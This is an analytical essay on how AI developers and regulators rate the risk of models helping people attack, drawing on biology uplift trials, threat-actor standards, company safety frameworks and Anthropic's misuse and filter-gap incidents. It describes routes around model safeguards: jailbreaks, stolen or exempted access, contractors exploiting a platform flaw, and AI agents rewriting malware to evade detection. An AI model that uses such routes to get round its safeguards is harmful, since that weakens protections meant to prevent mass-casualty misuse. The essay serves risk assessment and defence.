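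Outsiders can also test whether a fixed standard has been met, which they can't do with a yearly probability of attack. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can see whether the guards stopped the mock attackers, and the AI Security Institute could see whether a model got into a network. If a company publishes its assumptions about the attacker, an auditor can repeat the test or point out that the assumed attacker was too weak.

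A fixed standard works better against attackers who adapt, at least within its limits. Guards who can defeat the assumed force at any gate don't need to predict which gate it will attack. Testers can apply the same idea to a model's safeguards. The OpenAI system card describes simulated attackers who read each answer and change their approach. The company gives them a set number of attempts and counts the defence as successful only if every attempt fails.

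### What a fixed attacker leaves out

Critics can reply that the regulator still relied on likelihood to choose the attacker. Nuclear guards train to stop a small armed group rather than five hundred soldiers with tanks, partly because the larger attack seems so improbable. In a 1986 statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the risk of sabotage as very low while also saying it couldn't measure that risk. OpenAI makes similar judgements when choosing which threats to track. It moved nuclear weapons out of its most closely tracked categories, citing the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material and specialised equipment, as well as the secrecy that makes the subject hard to study.

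The objection is correct, but this judgement is easier than estimating a probability. A regulator only has to decide whether an attacker is credible enough to prepare for, and can raise the standard if intelligence reports get worse. A greater worry is that cost will influence the decision. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft design basis threat after the nuclear industry objected. The commission said it had looked again at the intelligence. The auditors thought the process gave the impression that the industry's view of what it could reasonably defend against had influenced the result. An AI company that chooses which attacker to prepare for has a stronger temptation to choose a weak one, since it also pays for the defence. It can at least publish a description of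 the strongest attacker it considered and explain why it went no further.

Ignoring likelihood can also exaggerate the danger of unlikely attacks. French and colleagues make this criticism of CARVER, a tool that ranks attacks by vulnerability and consequence alone, especially for attacks that the attacker has little ability to carry out. An organisation may then neglect smaller attacks that are much more likely. In the table, a company that looked only at conditional risk would put all its effort into the pathogen, even if there were only ten cells and the hospital attacks killed more people on average.

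A rough rating of the threat can reduce this problem. The national assessment that French and colleagues describe rated terrorists' intent and their current capability, with capability running from 0 (no evidence that they could carry out an attack) to 4 (credible intelligence that they could do so inside the United States). The officials used these ratings in place of a probability because there had been too few attacks to calculate one. But a group rated 4 is not necessarily twice as likely to attack as one rated 2, so multiplying such ratings could bring back the errors of a risk matrix.

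French and colleagues argue that organisations can't fairly compare their risks if each makes its own assumptions about the threat, and that a central authority should at least set those assumptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for power plants. AI developers mostly choose which attackers to test against, so two companies could both report that their safeguards held even though one had tested against students and the other against professional hackers. A shared description of the attacker would make the results comparable, but it would not help a company choose between biology and hacking, where the attackers differ in number as well as skill.

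The number of attackers matters most when a defence sometimes fails. Suppose a developer will accept one successful pathogen attack in 1,000 years. With the ten cells in the table, there is one attempt in 1,000 years, so the safeguards could fail every time and still meet the target. With ten thousand cells, there is an attempt every year, and the safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. The conditional risk is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to decide which standard to meet.

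A reactor owner can largely ignore this difference, because attackers have to come to the site and the guards are expected to stop every group. A public AI model has many users at once, and if one of them publishes a way around its safeguards, the others can copy it the same day.

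## How much a model helps depends on who uses it

The chance that an attack succeeds depends on who attempts it, and a model may help one attacker much more than another. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on a difficult molecular biology test. AI models working alone scored 49%, human experts 33%, and novices who could consult the models 25%, perhaps partly because the novices often trusted the models too little. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model beats experts, even though novices using it do not. An assessor worried about amateurs might find the novices' score fairly reassuring, but one worried about a state weapons programme would need to know how experts score with a model's help, which the researchers did not measure.

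### Difference, ratio and comparison group

Researchers report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If people succeed with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, then:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and a trained team's from 20% to 30%. The model multiplies the novice's chance by 10 and the team's by only 1.5, but it would add about one success per hundred attempts by novices and ten per hundred attempts by trained teams. A company that sets its threshold as a ratio will worry mainly about novices, which makes sense only if there are far more novices than trained teams.

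Some trials report uplift as a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), which can make it look larger. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio, since the margin of error they give is for an odds ratio.

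Both measures also depend on the comparison group, which represents what the attacker would do without the model. In most biology trials, the comparison group can search the internet but can't use a chatbot. This is a reasonable way to measure what AI as a whole adds, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to release one more model, because an attacker could already use a rival's.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial outside biology in which the comparison group used an older model. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The difference would probably have been much larger if the comparison group had used no AI.

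A model's measured benefit also depends on what the comparison group is given to read. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the main scientific paper they needed. Those with models scored 53%, while those without scored 58%. The researchers think the models' usual advantage came partly from finding such papers. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

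*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because people use it loosely. The word does not specify how researchers designed a study, what quantity they estimated or whether the effect was good or bad.

### Four biology trials

Developers and policymakers can compare the trial by Zhang and colleagues with three others. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, includes a trial of planning for biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of novices working in a real laboratory. In the newest and largest trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people to plan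 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In all four trials, the comparison group had the internet but no AI model.

| Trial | Participants | Task and time | Result without a model | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, up to two days | Average mark of 25% | Average mark of 63% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work, eight weeks | 6.6% finished the core tasks | 5.2% finished the core tasks |
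| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer, up to 13 hours | About 5% accuracy | Over 17% accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Write an attack plan, one or two days | Baseline for experts' ratings | Material improvement only for radiological plans |

Anthropic's 63% is a score that specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte gave to written plans, not the probability that an attack would succeed. All the participants made critical failures. The trial used Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. The company now runs these expensive trials only on weaker models, when it is unsure which level of safeguards they need.

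The uplift was 2.53 times, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) gives the group size as 8 to 10 people, which is too few to establish whether the model was really below the threshold. If the comparison group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would cause that change. The average score with the model had a margin of 13 points either way, and a score of 70% would have reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

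The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. One group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of the 77 people in that group finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

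The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On one task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced success, to 2.62.

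### Why similar novices got different results

The laboratory and computer trials both tested beginners and used largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The obvious difference is that people in the laboratory had to work with their hands. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. People in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical steps are easier to follow on video than in writing.

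But lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task required people to choose the right genetic material before starting work at the bench. In the group with models, 56 people seemed to have chosen correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

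The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so the others might not have matched them even with better advice. Still, models gave some of the bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The laboratory result therefore probably understates what a novice could do today. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) argues more generally that relying on people's inexperience in the laboratory is a weak security strategy, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic skills.

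Trials go out of date partly because they are slow. According to METR (2026), the laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million.

Even a trial with current models would represent only some attackers. The novices in the laboratory trial were paid and had a well-equipped workplace and free materials, while a novice attacker would have to find a laboratory and buy materials without attracting attention. But the participants had only eight weeks and couldn't ask an expert for help. They are a reasonable stand-in for a student with access to a university laboratory and little time. The computer trial better represents someone who needs to solve one technical problem and can get others to do the practical work.

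### A named attacker with a budget

Gupta and colleagues described their attacker in the most detail. Participants planning chemical, biological or radiological attacks played a lone extremist with $7,500, while those planning nuclear attacks played a smuggler with $75,000. Nobody could have finished a degree in the subject, but everyone except those planning nuclear attacks had to have taken at least one relevant college-level course. Experts who didn't know which participants had used a model then rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

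The results show that a model's expertise alone is a poor measure of how much it helps users. Experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans met the researchers' standard for material uplift. In biology, the model reached expert level in 19% of plans and produced no material uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers tested the model again, and it no longer met the standard for any kind of weapon.

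That strict standard required the model to improve both new plans and revisions of existing ones, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the rating scale. For chemical weapons, the model helped people revise the practical parts of their plans but did not improve the science. The rule could therefore clear a model that helps someone revise a plan they already have. The experts also judged plans that nobody carried out. A result for someone with $7,500 may not apply to a group with ten times as much.

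Developers have also begun to test more skilled users. Anthropic ran two biology trials with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the results, the participants were biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise. In one trial, none of them produced a plan that graders thought both benefited a lot from the model and could realistically work.

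In the other, on writing virology protocols, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2* of the same summary. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants had averaged 5.6 failures with the older Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than with Opus 4.6, so a difference of one failure may be due to chance. These figures can't extend the earlier series of novice trials, because a fall in failures among trained biologists is weak evidence of whether a beginner could now succeed.

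### How persistence changes the answer

A trial has a time limit, but an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% chance per try, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within five tries and an 87% chance within 100. Zhang asks whether five or 100 tries better fits an attacker's time and money. The AI company Magic's policy helps answer this because it describes a specific attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power.

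The number of tries also depends on how much time and money each one takes. Asking a chatbot a question takes seconds, while repeating a laboratory procedure may take weeks. Suppose each laboratory try costs $1,000 and takes two weeks. A lone attacker with $7,500 can afford seven tries, which gives a 13% chance of success. Someone with $100,000 can afford 100, but would need almost four years to make them one after another. Ten people dividing the tries among themselves and working in parallel could finish in 20 weeks.

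A model can therefore help an attacker without making any single try more likely to work. If it halves the time each try takes, an attacker who had time for five tries can make ten, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 18%. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory trial, where people with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than people without them.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. A person who doesn't understand why an experiment failed may repeat the same mistake a hundred times. The table compares three invented cases.

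| Case | Chance of success within 5 tries | Chance of success within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every attacker has a 2% chance on each try | 10% | 87% |
| Half of attackers have a 4% chance on each try, and half have no chance | 9% | 49% |
| Each try has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance that police catch the attacker | 8% | 17% |

A tester who allowed only five tries could hardly tell these cases apart, but they are very different for an attacker who keeps trying. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt the first row, because 94% of participants never finished the core tasks even though they could repeat each task as often as they liked. Either their tries took too long or the same obstacles kept stopping the same people. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

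The last row shows why detection matters more against persistent attackers. If each try carries a 10% chance of arrest, making 100 tries instead of five only doubles the chance of success. Closing an attacker's account has a much weaker effect, because the attacker may be able to open another.

### Attackers whom a company has caught

Anthropic says it can't translate test results into real risk, partly because it is uncertain about attackers' characteristics and skill levels. Some evidence about attackers comes from past misuse of its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The people involved included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial spyware sellers and political activists.

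Unlike the novices in the trials, many of the hackers among them already had targets and a way to profit from an attack, and they used Claude to work faster and on a larger scale. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, the group's AI agents kept rewriting them until the software no longer detected them. A trial that measures only whether someone can complete a task would miss most of this advantage.

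Some of the criminals relied on persistence. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in them. If only one app in 10,000 had contained something useful, the search would still have found 180 such apps. Few hackers would have had the patience to do this by hand, so an assessor who assumed a human working pace would have badly underestimated the number of tries.

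The cases also show that an attacker's skill and money are harder to judge than a profile suggests. Anthropic says investigators can no longer reliably tell who is behind an operation from how sophisticated it is, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to require skilled teams. Ready-made hacking tools built around AI agents are free to download. Attackers can also steal computing power. One attacker used a victim's access key to an AI service for about three weeks, so the cost of the model didn't limit the attack.

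But the cases are a poor guide to what attackers are like in general. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. The company sees only what happens on its own service, so it would miss someone who used another company's model or ran a freely available one on a private computer. It could also miss a careful attacker who split a project into innocent-looking questions across several accounts. Some of those it caught were careless. The criminal who searched the apps had left a server address and several passwords exposed.

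An assessor can't use the groups a company finds to calculate how often people attempt an attack. A company that finds ten groups in a year might be catching half of them, which would mean there were 20, or 1%, which would mean there were 1,000. The company doesn't know which is closer, because it can't count the groups it missed. If it finds twice as many the next year, attackers might have become more common or its investigators might have improved.

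A lack of cases is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models and points to their strong safeguards. Attackers may have given up because of those safeguards, found it easier to use weaker models, or avoided detection.

Developers can still use the cases to correct their assumptions about attackers. For example, testers who give a simulated lone hacker $1,000 to spend on AI should also run the test without a spending limit, since a real hacker might be using a stolen API key.

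## How AI developers' published frameworks define and rate risk

Developers' frontier safety frameworks describe the attackers they worry about and the risk they will accept. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is the company's own policy, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets Californian and European rules. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. METR also lists Meta and Microsoft, which published their frameworks in February 2025.

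| Developer | What the company rates | Likelihood | Attackers named for biological weapons | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | What a model can do or help someone do | Says it estimates probability, but publishes no figure | Novices with a basic relevant background; experts | High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development |
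| Google DeepMind | Capability, with thresholds worded as expected harm | Considered when judging safeguards, with no figure | "Low to medium resourced actors" | A model near a threshold needs a response plan, and one that reaches it needs an acceptable residual risk before release |
| Anthropic | Capability in its policy, overall risk in its Risk Reports | Discussed mostly in words | People with a basic technical background; well-resourced teams | Reaching a threshold calls for a strong argument that the model is safe |
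| Meta | How far a model would enable a catastrophic scenario | No figure | Low-, moderate- and high-skill actors | High risk rules out release, and critical risk stops development |
| Microsoft | Capability, from low to critical | No figure | Actors trying to build and use a weapon | High or critical risk requires further review and safeguards before release |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all combine the threat-actor framing with the likelihood-and-impact framing, in roughly the same order. They imagine an attacker to set a capability threshold, then test the model against it. They consider likelihood mainly when judging whether the safeguards are good enough. None publishes a limit on the yearly probability of an attack or on expected harm.

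### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a biological capability largely by the skill of the attacker it would help. A model reaches the High level if it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the help against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process for a regulated or new threat without human help.

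OpenAI describes the risk that each threshold represents. For the High level in biology, this is a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups. OpenAI's tests measure how much the model helps, and the company infers from them that attacks would become more common. OpenAI says that when it assesses its safeguards, it also evaluates how likely severe harm would be once the model is in use with those safeguards in place, but it gives no scale for this judgement.

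The Frontier Governance Framework is worded more like a conventional risk assessment. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It does this "where appropriate and practicable" by sorting models into three tiers, but the tiers describe what a model could do or help someone do. The upper two tiers for biology repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and neither contains a probability. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI calculates a probability and keeps it private or treats the tier itself as the estimate.

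The two documents also define severe harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework follows California's definition and includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would count under the second definition but not the first. OpenAI uses nearly the same capability levels in both documents, even though the dollar thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A model that can't help novices start a pandemic might still make it noticeably easier to carry out an attack that kills 60 people.

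The newer document does add a useful step for dealing with attackers who adapt. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For example, if it had accepted a model because no one could get around a particular filter, a published method for doing so would be a clear reason to reassess the risk.

### Expected harm without a calculation

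Google DeepMind words its thresholds in terms of likelihood and impact. A model reaches the threshold for biological and similar weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold for cyberattacks also refers to additional expected harm but doesn't specify a type of attacker.

An assessor who took this wording literally would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack. Suppose tests show that a model raises an attacker's chance of success by five percentage points, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The model adds 50 expected deaths a year if someone tries once every 100 years, but only one every two years if someone tries once every 10,000 years. The test result is the same in both cases, but the model might cross the threshold only in the first. In practice, Google DeepMind checks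 for the threshold with "early warning evaluations", which test the model's capabilities against particular threat scenarios. It does not publish the rate of attempts it assumes or the amount of expected harm that counts as severe.

The number of attempts matters later, when Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards are strong enough. The company says it may consider how likely misuse is, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. If attempts seem rare, weaker safeguards may be enough. This inference makes sense for common crimes, where there are plenty of cases to count, but it is risky for a catastrophic attack, because attackers may have stayed away due to the same safeguards the company is now thinking of relaxing.

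Google DeepMind's framework also measures added risk against two baselines. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the company compares it with a world without generative AI. To decide whether to release the model, the company may compare it with other companies' models. It notes that a release probably adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public.

Suppose there would be one successful attack every 1,000 years without generative AI, and a rival's poorly protected model has raised that to three. A new model of equal ability could have caused the same increase by itself, so it reaches the threshold. But releasing it might add almost no risk, since attackers can already use the rival's model. Google DeepMind could reasonably approve the release for that reason. Every other developer could reason the same way, and no one would be responsible for the two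 extra attacks.

Google DeepMind decides how well to protect a model's weights by considering who might steal them. It argues that the people who would gain most from help with biological weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the weights, so it recommends security somewhat above the second of RAND's five levels. It does acknowledge that a leak could be very damaging. But the people who use stolen weights need not be the ones who stole them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report considers a thief who makes an unprotected copy widely available. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but it would give the model to people who could never have stolen it themselves.

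### Anthropic's thresholds and ratings

Of the three companies, Anthropic describes potential attackers in the most detail. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its threshold for new weapons covers a well-resourced team, which might have millions of dollars and several people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model reaches the second threshold if the team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

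Anthropic says that once a model reaches a threshold, its developer should make a strong argument that such attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic therefore defines the threshold by an attacker's abilities but the safety standard by likelihood. It recommends this standard to the whole industry. It expects to meet the standard itself for known weapons, but says it can't guarantee that against attackers who keep adapting.

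In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company says its models may already give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat it is concerned about more closely, and scarce expertise may be what holds most programmes back. But the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording covers only one way a model could help. A threshold is also a weak commitment if a company can narrow it as its models approach it.

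Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the danger from all its models together, including those it uses only internally. In February 2026, it rated four threats. For each, it described the threat and the role of AI, discussed the potential impact and likelihood, and gave a verbal rating. The section on known weapons begins with individuals and groups of modest means who want to commit mass murder. To show how much damage a pathogen can do, Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars. It says that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and have killed few people with them, but that AI could materially increase the danger. It concludes that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are fairly rare. Anthropic therefore argues from likelihood and impact, but gives no figure for either.

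Anthropic's rating depended mostly on the ways an attacker might get dangerous help despite the filters on its stronger models. It listed eight and redacted one. For example, an attacker could use a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards), buy one on the black market, or steal access from a customer whom Anthropic had exempted from the filters. One life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 such exemptions.

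Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worried most about jailbreaks that work on almost any dangerous question without making the answers worse. It paid outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new one, and said it knew of none that had become public since May 2025. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

Marginal risk and industry-wide risk received the same rating, "very low." Anthropic uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk its models add to that from other developers' models. Industry-wide risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers each added as much risk as Anthropic, the industry-wide risk could be ten times Anthropic's share. A scale on which both are "very low" is too coarse to show whether the industry as a whole is becoming dangerous.

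Anthropic gave new weapons a higher rating than known ones, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", even though it thought new weapons were much harder to make and did not believe its best model could help enough to matter. It probably did so because the damage could be far greater and it knew less about the threat. Anthropic said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most. Someone who took the ratings as a measure of likelihood alone would wrongly conclude that new weapons were the more likely threat.

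According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in August that each relevant threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to develop such a weapon, that each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and that a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the three gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the total risk and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000, which are the figures that ten actors would produce.

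Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. In February it cited an estimate that the pandemic cost $13.8 trillion in lost output. On those figures, the expected loss is between about $700 million and $280 billion a year, and "low" covers that whole range. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines would need to know which end of the range is more accurate.

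In August, Anthropic also wrote out a formula for the expected harm from misalignment, where a model itself acts against its developer's wishes. The formula multiplies the probability of each kind of misalignment by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. An assessor could use the same formula for misuse by replacing misaligned behaviour with attempted attacks.

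### The filters that were off for eleven months

The August report also contained a correction. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not work on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

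Outside firms had vetted these people. Anthropic says many of these firms could not have screened out even the attackers in its threat model for known weapons, and it thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms.

Anthropic then had a model search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap caused any real-world harm. Even so, it changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), none of the current ratings is above "low".

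The attackers, their skills and their aims were the same before and after Anthropic discovered the gap. An assessor who starts from threat actors would say that the company had misjudged the attackers' opportunity. February's list of eight routes did not include getting hired by a contractor, because Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk. The filters provided no protection against someone who took that route. The assessor would add the route to the list, close it, and look for others like it.

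In another incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key, and for about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. The list did include a similar threat, attackers who steal access from an exempted customer, which Anthropic had judged in February to be unlikely but not implausible.

An assessor who uses likelihood and impact would ask how likely it was that one of the 50,000 contractors wanted to build a weapon. If one person in ten million does, and the contractors were a random sample, the chance was about 1 in 200. An attacker who knew about the gap could have applied for the job to exploit it, in which case the random-sample assumption would be wrong. But Anthropic didn't know about the gap, and the search found no sign that anyone had used it. This assessor could reasonably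 conclude that the gap did little to increase the chance of an attack.

The stronger reason for a higher rating is that the discovery suggests there may be other gaps. Suppose an assessor in February had thought there was a 5% chance that some unknown gap made the risk 20 times as high. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk would have been about twice what it would be with no gap. If finding one gap raised the assessor's estimate of the chance of another to 25%, the average would be nearly six times as high, so the risk estimate would about triple even if no attacker had changed. Anthropic similarly says the discovery makes other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. Kaplan and Garrick would have put such problems in their category for scenarios that the analysts had not thought of.

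Anthropic had expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten. In February, it said it would treat any period when failed filters let harmful answers through as somewhat worse than a period when such a jailbreak was available. The filters were down for these contractors every day for eleven months.

Part of the reassurance Anthropic offers is that most of the contractors' conversations were short, but that matters only if short conversations don't help an attacker much. In February, it admitted that it was not confident about this and that an attacker might get a detailed plan in a single session. thezvi points out that an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one good answer.

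A capability threshold would not have reflected any of this, because the models had the same abilities with the filters on or off, and Anthropic had already placed them under its stronger protections.

### Why companies rate capability anyway

A model's capabilities are easier to measure than the number of would-be attackers, and if a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it doesn't matter how many people want one. Google DeepMind uses this reasoning when it treats a model that reaches none of the company's thresholds as an acceptable risk. Automated capability tests are also quick to repeat, which matters to OpenAI because it now releases models often. And setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize a release after seeing the results.

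The reasoning is strongest for weak models, because once every new model is above a threshold, the threshold can't show which is more dangerous. Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has required its stronger protections for every model at least as capable as that one. The rule is cautious and avoids a long argument about each release. But it treats a model that barely exceeds Opus 4 the same as one several generations ahead, which might need much better protection.

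Thresholds can also miss danger from models just below them. A model that helps each attacker half as much as the threshold requires, but is available to a hundred times as many attackers, may cause far more harm than a model above the threshold that only a few vetted testers can use. Google DeepMind considers the number of users in its residual risk assessment, which applies only to models that have reached a threshold. The company reduced this problem in April 2026 by adding a lower threshold for weapons that could do significant but not severe harm.

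Another objection is that a capability level means little unless the company says who is using the model. The trials with novices showed that a model can outscore experts on a biology test while the people using it do worse than the experts.

Zhang found that developers' policies were vague about attackers, and the current documents still are, even where they specify a type of attacker. OpenAI's novice has a basic relevant background, while Anthropic's attacker might have a degree in any science or engineering subject. A computer science graduate would clearly fit Anthropic's description but might not fit OpenAI's. Google DeepMind describes its attackers by their resources, so a virologist and a teenager who both have no money could belong to the same group.

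The thresholds for novices don't specify how much time or money the attacker has, or how many attempts they can make. Anthropic's best-known trial gave participants two days to write a plan, although the company expects a real attacker to spend months on the work. The trial therefore didn't measure the threat the company had described, and more time could have raised or lowered the result. Two days may still be a sensible limit for an expensive experiment.

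OpenAI tries to tie its thresholds to real danger by tracking only capabilities it can measure with tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It also requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes dangers that people would have time to correct. These conditions make a high test score more likely to indicate real danger, but they also encourage a company to concentrate on what it can test. For example, OpenAI treats long-running autonomous action as a subject for research, partly because it can't yet measure this capability well enough.

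### What European law requires

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks them to develop risk scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The code also asks them to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers that they can define by a model's capabilities.

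The code lets companies express an estimate as a numerical range, a matrix, or a verbal rating such as "moderate". It asks them to estimate probability but allows them to sort models into capability tiers. This probably explains why OpenAI says it does both in its Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as the company's public summary under the code. A company can do both without publishing how it got from its probability estimates to its tiers.

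The Frontier Model Forum is more doubtful about probabilities than the European code, but both call for scenarios. A well-described scenario is a good starting point for an estimate. Anthropic's three-step calculation for new weapons starts this way, with a particular kind of attacker, and estimates whether that attacker would try, succeed and use the result.

### Checks by outsiders

Companies still do most of this rating themselves. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they rely largely on what the company chooses to report. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) similarly criticises Google DeepMind for relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to anyone outside. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review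 of a Risk Report, but it had not asked for one when the August report was published.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer with access to some unpublished material, examined the part of the February report about AI that automates research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". The review did not cover weapons, though Anthropic had given known weapons a similar rating, "very low but not negligible".

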